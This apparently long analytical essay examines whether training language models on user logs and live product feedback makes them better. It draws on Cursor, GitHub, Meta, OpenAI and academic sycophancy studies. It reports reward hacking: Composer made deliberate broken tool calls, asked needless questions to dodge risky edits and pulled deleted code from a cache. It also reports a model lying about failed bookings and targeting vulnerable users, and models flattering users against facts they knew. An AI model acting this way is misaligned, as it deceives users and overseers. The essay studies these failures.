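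Scores for following instructions and for general quality mostly rose, while scores for knowledge barely moved. Li and colleagues' two models stayed within 0.2 points of their original MMLU-Pro scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues found no real change in Qwen3-8B on tests of common sense and of resistance to popular falsehoods. One would expect this if conversation logs mainly teach a model how to present what it already knows. Style is also easy to learn. In another experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, after a model trained on only 50 replies from a simulated user with clear tastes, a judge preferred its new answers 85% of the time.

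Some of the improvement goes beyond style, though. Programs check the answers in IFEval, so longer or friendlier writing cannot raise that score by itself, and Qwen3-8B also improved on hard prompts. A model that follows word limits more often is more useful, even if training added no new knowledge.

All the models in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and their gains showed no clear trend with size. Wang and colleagues' larger model improved slightly more on WildBench than their smaller one. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiment, the smaller Qwen3 model improved more on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard prompts. These results are a poor guide to how much the leading models would improve, because those models make fewer mistakes and users have more trouble spotting them.

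### User logs and equal amounts of other data

None of these experiments trained one copy of a model on user logs and another on an equal amount of other data. Liu and colleagues kept the amounts equal, at 20,000 conversations per run, but both kinds of data came from users. Training on requests that led to complaints improved WildBench scores no more than training on random requests. Jin and colleagues' controls isolate the value of complaints and profiles, but both arms used the same users' requests.

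Wang and colleagues come closest, because they also applied DRIFT to UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from several models. The table gives each model's best score in the first two rounds of DRIFT training, with AlpacaEval corrected for length:

| Model and test | Before training | User data (WildFeedback) | Synthetic data (UltraFeedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, WildBench | 48.7 | 51.7 | 50.9 |
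| 7 billion parameters, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 39.7 | 42.7 | 40.4 |
| 14 billion parameters, WildBench | 55.1 | 58.4 | 59.3 |
| 14 billion parameters, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 43.6 | 47.5 | 48.5 |

User data worked better for the smaller model and synthetic data for the larger one. Wang and colleagues set out to test their method, not to compare the two sources, and they don't present the datasets as equal in size. The synthetic runs may also have started from the 491 real conversations. Even so, there is no sign here that real users' dissatisfaction is much more useful than GPT-4's scores.

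If each of Kleine Buening and colleagues' 50,000 interactions contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 50 million tokens, less than a thousandth of one percent of Olmo 3's pretraining text. Adding that many tokens of random web pages would probably not change a model measurably, so the same volume of logs would improve it more. But examples from annotators or from another model would probably also help more than the web pages would. A more informative experiment would spend the same amount of money on each source, including the cost of running the product that produces the logs, and have people who supplied none of the data judge the results.

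## Do models improve when trained inside live products?

A company with a live product, unlike researchers who work with old public logs, can train on conversations with its current model, release the result within hours, and measure the effect with an A/B test. Several companies have published results from such tests, and most report gains. But the training score came from users' reactions in only some of these cases, and increased use doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more capable.

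### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

The simplest live feedback is a single keystroke. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor uses these keystrokes for reinforcement learning. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is:

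0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the old model made 100 suggestions and a programmer accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and she would accept 38.4% of them, again about 30. She would get as many useful suggestions and about 21 fewer useless ones. That makes the product better, but the improvement looks more like learning when to suggest nothing than learning to write better code.

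GitHub reached a similar result without using live reactions as the reward. It first trained the model behind next edit suggestions, a feature of its coding assistant Copilot, on internal pull requests. That model did worse than an ordinary language model because it too rarely suggested changes to unfinished code. Pull requests contain the final changes but not the order in which the programmer made them, the attempts she abandoned, or the moments when it was best to suggest nothing. GitHub then recorded editing sessions by internal volunteers, and a model trained on those was the first to beat the ordinary models. For later versions, it added reinforcement learning with a large reasoning model as the grader.

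The table gives A/B results for three releases, each compared with the version then in use. The last column is calculated from the first two, assuming that the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
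| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The November figures are close to Cursor's, which suggests that an AI grader, too, can teach a model to hold back bad suggestions. The two products had different starting points, however, so the figures are not a direct comparison of methods. GitHub still needed its users to determine which model was best. Over the summer it tested nearly thirty candidates, and none was good enough to replace the May model.

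The volunteers' sessions are better evidence for the value of interaction data, because they showed work in progress, which finished code does not. GitHub also found that a small set of high-quality sessions worked better than a larger, less curated set. However, the volunteers were GitHub's own staff, so a company could collect such data without a large customer base.

Acceptance is also a risky target. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, about Copilot's older code completion feature, explains that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code. A newer model increased these by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. It also responded 35% faster, which may explain some of the increase, since a suggestion is more useful if it arrives before the programmer has typed the line.

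### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer does larger jobs than Tab, such as editing several files and running commands, so feedback on its work is harder to interpret. Cursor, which SpaceX has since renamed Grok Build, trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions. Simulating the user is difficult, and the simulated computer has to be convincing too. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake.

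Real sessions avoid both problems. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle that starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases the new version if its results are not significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

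The speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Each update changes the model's behaviour a little, so reactions to the old version become less reliable evidence about the new one. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is noisy even with on-policy data, and that they need large batches to see progress. Older data would also make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

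Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with users who had chosen Auto, the setting that lets Cursor pick the model:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that persist in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-ups | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor does not publish the underlying rates. If 10% of Composer's answers had led to a dissatisfied follow-up and the change is relative, the new rate would be 9.69%, or about three fewer such follow-ups per thousand answers. An A/B test would need about 72,000 answers in each group for that difference to be twice its standard error. Cursor has enough traffic to detect this, so the gains are probably real, but they are modest. Some of them may come from faster responses, because users may complain less when they wait less.

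### Broken tool calls and needless questions

During this training, Composer found two ways to earn a better score without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, on the reasonable assumption that it was useless for training. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which caused those examples to be discarded.

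Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. A real attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call gets no score because Cursor originally discarded those examples. Training then makes real attempts at hard tasks less likely without penalizing broken calls, so broken calls become a larger share of what the model does. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

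The other loophole was asking questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalise asking too often. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised.

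Giving a zero score for doing nothing made Tab better, because unwanted suggestions distract programmers. It was a mistake for Composer, whose users had asked for the work. The second loophole could even have improved one of the measures in Cursor's A/B test, because a larger share of a model's edits will persist if it makes only easy ones.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in front of live users than in a simulation, because people trying to finish a job won't put up with it. They describe each attempted hack as a bug report. This seems too generous to the method. The extra questions may well have annoyed users, but the reward did not measure that annoyance, and Cursor's staff had to find the problem themselves. Live training does have the advantage of letting a company see the problem in its product data.

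### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

The most detailed public account of training in a live product comes from Nie and colleagues at Meta, who trained 15 versions of the model behind the company's AI characters. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024. Meta then deployed the other eight by April 2025 and compared each with its predecessor in a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

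Breadth, one of Meta's two measures of engagement, is the average share of periods, presumably days, on which a user engages with the characters at all. Suppose 200 people in a test group of 1,000 each chat on two days in a week, and the rest don't chat at all. That makes 400 of 7,000 possible user-days, so breadth is 5.7%. An increase of 8.8%, the largest Meta reported, would raise it to 6.2%.

Depth is the total amount of engagement divided by the number of people who engaged. Meta does not specify how it measures engagement, but it could be by counting messages. The largest increase in depth was 19.4%. This measure can mislead if the group of active users changes. Suppose 80 people send an average of 47.5 messages and 20 casual users send 10 each, for an overall average of 40. If all the casual users leave because of a new model, depth rises by 19%, although nobody is chatting more. If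 the new model instead attracts 20 more casual users, depth falls by 12.5%, although total messages increase. An increase in both measures is therefore more convincing than an increase in either alone.

Seven of the eight deployed models increased both. Nie and colleagues give exact figures for three versions:

| Version | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
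| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Some of these gains came from new features rather than better training. Version 9 let users ask the characters for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. In version 10 the characters could also send pictures unprompted, and breadth rose another 2.1%, though Meta made other improvements at the same time. A week is also too short to show whether people stay interested once a new feature or style becomes familiar.

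### The value of fresh conversations

In one experiment, Meta isolated the value of recent user data by training two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning. One was trained on prompts from conversations with the latest model, and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on the more recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

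Prompts matter this much partly because each one contains the start of a real conversation, including the model's earlier replies, and training changes only how the model continues it. A prompt collected from an old version therefore trains the model on a conversation it would no longer have. It may also teach the model the old version's habits, since Meta found that its models copy the style of earlier turns. The gain in breadth was about the same as the 1.52% Meta got from switching its reinforcement learning algorithm from online DPO to GRPO.

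The reward models also went out of date. Meta trained a new one whenever it had another batch of annotators' choices, and tested every model on every batch. The table shows how often each model picked the answer that annotators preferred in stored conversations, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model's latest data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
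|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did well on the batches it was trained on and much worse on the next ones. When annotators chatted with the model instead of judging stored conversations, accuracy on future batches was only 50% to 55%. Part of the drop may come from differences between batches, such as which models wrote the answers. Even so, a reward model trained only on judgements collected up to September would have been a poor guide to the product by October.

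These results support the argument that a steady supply of conversations is worth more than a large archive. They don't show that users' conversations are better than those of paid testers, because both sets of prompts in the A/B test came from users, and the judgements that quickly went out of date came from annotators.

### Annotators as the main source of the reward

Meta had millions of users, but it based the main reward on annotators' preferences because it could control their quality. Users' reactions were too noisy for this, so Meta used only two of them, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs-up, to help select training examples.

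In a small study, the two remaining signals had mostly agreed with the reward model trained on annotators' choices. This made them safer to use but limited how much they could add. A user signal would be most valuable where it correctly contradicted the annotators, but a company would have trouble telling those cases from noise. Nie and colleagues call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

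Users' conversations also supplied Meta with prompts and revealed failures that the team could fix. For example, the model often answered Hindi speakers in English. After Meta collected examples from live traffic and extra preference pairs, such failures fell from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult cases. Meta also reduced endless repetition by 57.8% in live traffic.

Finally, users' behaviour in an A/B test showed that version 12 was over-optimised, although the reward model gave it a 70.7% win rate. Without the test, Meta could have taken it for one of its best models. Meta also found that this version used too many emojis, so it adjusted the annotation guidelines and the mix of data. It kept the next three versions within a safer range of reward-model scores, and engagement started to rise again. In this case, user behaviour was more reliable than the reward model as a test of the finished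 model. Noisy reactions, averaged over many people, can show which of two versions is better even when they cannot show which of two answers is better.

### Clicks on adverts and resolved complaints

Meta did use people's behaviour as the reward in another product. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, a model that writes new versions of an advertiser's text. Meta trained it with data on how past adverts performed. A ten-week A/B test compared it with a model trained only to imitate selected adverts, and covered nearly 35,000 advertisers and 640,000 advert versions.

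AdLlama raised the share of viewers who clicked by 6.7% (p = 0.0296, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 12.7%), so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions, which may have given them a better chance of finding a successful one. The result is still some of the clearest evidence that behaviour can work as a reward. However, an advert has a simple purpose that one click measures fairly well, while a conversation has no such obvious measure of success. The feedback also came from people who saw the adverts, not from the advertisers who used the AI tool.

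Customer service also has a measurable outcome, because a company can record whether its agent resolved the problem. In March 2026, Intercom switched the main model in Fin, its customer service agent, from one of Anthropic's to its own, Apex. VentureBeat reports that Intercom post-trained an existing model with reinforcement learning based on whether real customer problems were resolved. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, the share of problems resolved for one large gaming customer rose overnight from 68% to 75%, which cut the unresolved share by 22%.

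Intercom chose this customer as its example, so other customers may have seen smaller gains. The announcement also does not define "resolution". If a conversation counts as resolved when someone leaves without asking for a human, some of those people may have given up.

Intercom's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, told VentureBeat that pretraining is "kind of a commodity now" and that the hard part is post-training, which requires proprietary data. But Fin attributes the improvement in its next model, Apex 2.0, to a stronger base model combined with new post-training data. It says Apex 2.0 achieves 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented facts) than Apex 1.0, but gives no result for either change alone. Even if anyone can get a base model, a better one can still improve the product.

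The social network RedNote also published a live test of its AI search, *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), in which each experimental group received 10% of traffic. More people spent time reading the newly trained model's answers than those of a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Searchers also seemed to rephrase their questions less often. The second result is more informative, because people may spend time on an answer that is useful or on one that is hard to follow.

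### Engagement, satisfaction and ability

These tests measure different things. Meta's characters became more engaging, but people may chat longer because they enjoy it, because they are lonely, or because the model keeps misunderstanding them. Fewer dissatisfied messages to Composer and fewer hidden suggestions in Copilot are better signs of satisfaction. None of these figures measures whether a model can solve harder problems than before.

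Standard tests can show that, and Meta published scores for version 7, the last before the public launch. Meta built it on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters:

| Test | Llama | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.5 | 84.8 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 95.1 | 92.3 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 68.0 | 50.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 80.5 | 77.4 |
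| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 86.0 | 66.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 46.7 | 39.3 |

Version 7 was worse on every test, with the largest losses in programming and competition maths, probably because the team was training a model for social chat. Most scores were fairly stable from version 2 to version 7, so much of the decline probably happened early. Public feedback after launch cannot have caused the losses, and Meta does not report the same scores for later versions.

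The characters did get better at staying in role. Their rate of breaking instructions, as judged by another model, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 7.5% in version 7 and 5.8% in version 8. Most of this improvement also came before the launch, while annotators were marking violations and rewriting bad answers. A model can therefore get better at a product's main task while getting worse at others.

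Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored higher than Composer 2, which has the same base model, but most of the increase came from methods other than live feedback. According to Cursor's *Composer*, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on a harder version of CursorBench, compared with 52.2% for Composer 2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the score rose from 73.7% to 79.8%. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, more complex practice environments and new methods. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the tests pass.

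Reward hacking also occurred in simulated tasks. In one case, Composer 2.5 recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. But a program that checks tests is easier to fix than a reward based on users' ambiguous reactions.

### Composer's borrowed base

Cursor built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so its success does not show that a company with enough users can do without pretraining. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5, 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. Lee Robinson of Cursor said Kimi K2.5 accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says 85% of the computing went into its own additional training.

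Both sides can use this example. Cursor, which sold a coding tool, took a base model that its competitors could also get and built something close to the best models from much richer companies. This supports the view that the advantage now lies in what a developer adds to the base model. But Cursor's training depended on the work Moonshot had already done, and the share of computing used in each stage doesn't measure how much that stage contributed to the model's ability. Cursor may also have had to pay for the base model. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a platform run by another company, Fireworks, under an authorised commercial partnership.

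Most of what Cursor added was also further pretraining and simulated practice, not live feedback. Robinson explains the role of users in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026). In an outer loop, Cursor collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, comments and A/B results, and uses them to identify weaknesses and design tests and harder tasks. In an inner loop, the model trains on those tasks and receives rewards when, for example, its code passes the tests. Robinson sees more room for faster progress in the inner loop. Cursor also trains the model on users' reactions in real time, but in his account users mainly help Cursor decide what to teach it.

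In April 2026, when Cursor already had live feedback on a huge scale, it wrote that computing power was its bottleneck and that each increase had made its models meaningfully more capable. It then began training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Its user data may still have been valuable, since a company that already has plenty of feedback will gain more from whatever it lacks.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the jointly trained model's trillions of tokens of product data recorded how developers work and how agents interact with software, so the model could learn from the process as well as the finished code. The data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, so Cursor left that score out of its results. Cursor has not published a comparison with a version trained without the product data. To explain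 why Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0 against 40.4% for Grok 4.6, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* points to a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours.

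## Does what users approve of make a better model?

Meta, Cursor and the other companies with live products mostly measured approval, such as accepted edits, thumbs-ups or longer chats. Training on approval makes a model better only to the extent that approval reflects what users need. A thumbs-down on code that crashes is good evidence of what the user needs, but a thumbs-up on a response that blames a quarrel entirely on the user's brother may be poor evidence.

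Suppose a program writes ten answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest approval. If approval and benefit both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ (more exactly, if they are jointly normal), the kept answer beats an average one by this many standard deviations of benefit:

1.54 × ρ

The 1.54 is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the mean of a bell curve and the highest of ten random draws from it. With ρ = 0.5, the gain is 0.77. With ρ = 0 there is no gain, and with a negative ρ the selection makes users worse off, however many ratings the company has. The relevant correlation is among answers the current model writes. When a model often gives broken answers, disapproval mostly indicates failure. Once broken answers are rare, the remaining differences may be largely about tone, so users' ratings can become a worse guide as the model improves.

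### Four gaps between approval and benefit

Users often can't check an answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually doesn't already know. The simulated customers in Kongsilp's experiment could not see the database, so they thanked the agent for tasks it had failed. Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this, since people who lack the same information tend to make the same mistake.

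People also judge an answer before its consequences appear. An employee may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's draft of an angry email to his boss, and a week later regret sending it. By then his rating may already be in the training data.

People who give feedback, whether through clicks or public complaints, differ from those who don't. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* (October 2025), the interviewer suggested that a small, loud group had pushed OpenAI into reversing some changes after the GPT-5 launch. Altman replied that active AI users on Twitter use AI in extremely different ways from most other people. He gives usage data more weight than anecdotes, but thinks a company should look extra hard when the two disagree, because the anecdotes are very often right.

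Finally, what benefits a user may harm someone else. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, summarises a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in Science in March 2026. The researchers gave 11 models real requests for personal advice. People had told 39% of the askers that they were in the right, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. In about 2,000 stories where most readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be at fault, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

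The researchers then ran experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people were more certain they were right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet participants trusted the flattering AI more and were more eager to use it again. A company that trains on users' ratings would record their satisfaction but not the effect on the friend who never received an apology, because that friend doesn't rate the conversation.

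### Two warnings from 2024

Researchers had shown before the best-known failure in a live product that the choice of signal matters. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages that people had written to BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, in 2022 and early 2023. They trained classifiers to predict different reactions, such as whether the user would reply at all. For each turn the chatbot wrote 20 candidate messages, and one classifier picked the message most likely to get its reaction. Crowd workers compared the results with the original chatbot's messages, and another model checked them for bad behaviour:

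| Signal used to pick messages | Wins minus losses, in points | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% | 20% |
| User replies | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21% |
| User's reply has at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 20% |
| User's reply is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 22.5% |

Choosing messages likely to get any reply made the chatbot more controversial but not more popular. Pang and colleagues suspect that the chatbot provoked people into replying once more. Selecting for joy halved the controversial messages, though they note that this could steer the chatbot away from serious subjects such as injustice. They did not test the new versions on live users, so the experiment does not show how people would have reacted over time.

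Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, went further and trained a small Llama model over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model already had safety training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to do something harmful. In another setting, it told customers that failed bookings had succeeded, since the customers could not see the error.

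The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-like chats susceptible, meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved badly only with them. A made-up example shows why average approval would hardly reveal this. Suppose 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones approve of honest advice, while 90% of susceptible ones approve of harmful encouragement. If the model gives everyone honest advice, its approval rate is 78.8%. If it encourages only the susceptible 2%, the rate rises to 80.2%, which a company would see as a small improvement.

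Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change either, and showed none in the 2% version. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers had decided in advance what the susceptible ones would reward. The study therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but provides little evidence of how many there are.

Later research suggests that a model can adjust to individuals without this kind of training. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that earlier conversations made models echo users' political views more, but only if they revealed something about those views. Users said the models understood their politics accurately about half the time. Echoing someone's politics is much milder than the behaviour Williams and colleagues produced, but it also depends on what the model knows about the person.

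### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published four days later, attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

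OpenAI gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an example shows how a minor signal can reverse the outcome. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total reward, the honest answer leads by:

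0.3(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.3 − 0.8w

With w = 0.2, the honest answer still scores 0.14 higher than the flattering one. Above w = 0.375, the flattering answer scores higher, even though the main signal still has most of the weight at that threshold.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

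By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' reactions therefore helped both cause and expose the failure. The A/B test had measured whether people liked the model at first, but a few days of public use produced complaints that its metrics had not captured.

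The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a company with plenty of data and experienced staff. It is weaker evidence about thumbs clicks in particular, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a version that had every change except the new signal. OpenAI also said the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

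OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. When it updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it added tests for unhealthy emotional dependence and for conversations about mental health. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of the chat interfaces, found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced fewer delusions, though it still did so to a substantial degree. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, according to Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026).

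### Sycophancy before anyone gives feedback

Sycophancy also has sources other than users' approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training on three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer, agreeing with a user's opinions, and protecting a user's self-image. After imitation training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

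The largest increase after imitation training came in a stage that used verifiable rewards, when Olmo 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the experiment did not test live thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings like OpenAI's. Still, it suggests that a company could ignore its users' ratings and produce a model that flatters them, because the example answers chosen by developers already teach it to do so.

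### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a stubborn user who holds a mistaken belief and offers a new argument in every message. They counted how often commercial models gave up the correct position and asserted the user's claim as true. Half of the 200 questions contained a false fact, and the other half contained a stereotype.

| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 | Stereotype, within 5 | Stereotype, within 25 |
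|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Few people would argue for 25 turns, so the figures for five turns are closer to ordinary use. The rates for false facts also include 2% to 8% of questions where the model did not state the correct position to begin with, and Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, so in those cases the model had the knowledge but gave the user a different answer. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports that UNESCO and University College London also found that pushback could quickly make popular models abandon established scientific facts,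 including some about the climate.

A single sycophancy score can be misleading, however. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven leading models 240 short moral cases and replayed each conversation with and without a line of pushback. The table shows how much the pushback raised the share of changed verdicts, in percentage points, for four of the models:

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
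|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. In this experiment, that held when users disputed an answer but not when they stated an opinion. The models also gave in far more often on cases where their own answers were divided from the start. Those cases are probably closer to the decisions people want advice on.

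*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared four companies' chat apps with their APIs and found that social sycophancy differed between them. A test through an API may therefore not describe what ordinary users see.

Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy is increasing. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский) describes a Stanford study of 50 known quirks in 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies and found no increase over time. It measured whether a model's first reply favoured the user's initial inclination, so the two studies may have measured different behaviours and both be right.

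### Where users are hard to fool

Supporters of live training reasonably reply that people with work to finish are, as Jackson and colleagues put it, "less forgiving" than a benchmark. A model that earns more reward from them must be better, but only if the reward captures what users want. Composer's reward did not do so when the model learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written.

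The reply is most convincing for code that must run. If a programmer gets an error a minute later, flattery won't make up for it, because she suffers the consequences of a bad answer herself. But she needs more than code that runs. The code may have a security hole, and she may approve of it for a year before someone exploits the hole. A specialist's review would be better evidence of security than whether she accepts the code or keeps it in the project.

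Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment extends the reply to some decisions that people can't test so quickly. They gave 1,500 people tasks such as dividing an investment portfolio or deciding how much money to share with a stranger. Each participant stated an initial leaning, and most then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. It still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations relative to people who had no chat. In tasks with a right answer, it also made people more accurate.

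When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. There was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Training on user approval would therefore have pushed the model in the right direction, at least on excessive flattery.

This seems to contradict the Stanford finding that people trusted a flattering AI more, but Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the two experiments made different comparisons. The Stanford experiment compared a sycophantic AI with one that avoided sycophancy, while theirs compared an ordinary, already sycophantic chatbot with a more sycophantic one. People may prefer some flattery to none but dislike too much. If so, training on approval would settle at a moderate level of flattery rather than increase it indefinitely, though that level could still do harm.

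The reply mostly fails for emotional advice. A person in distress may have no finished work to inspect, and relief is a real benefit even when the advice is bad. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, models weakened their stance more often after emotional appeals than after any other tactic, doing so in 44.3% of the turns that used them. A company that learned from such conversations would be collecting approval where models are especially likely to yield to the user.

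### Delayed outcomes, expert review and limits

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI first planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This would catch advice that users come to regret, but not an attachment that feels good for months. Yang and colleagues mention a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o. The grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton favour, such as exam results, don't depend on the user's feelings, but they are scarce.

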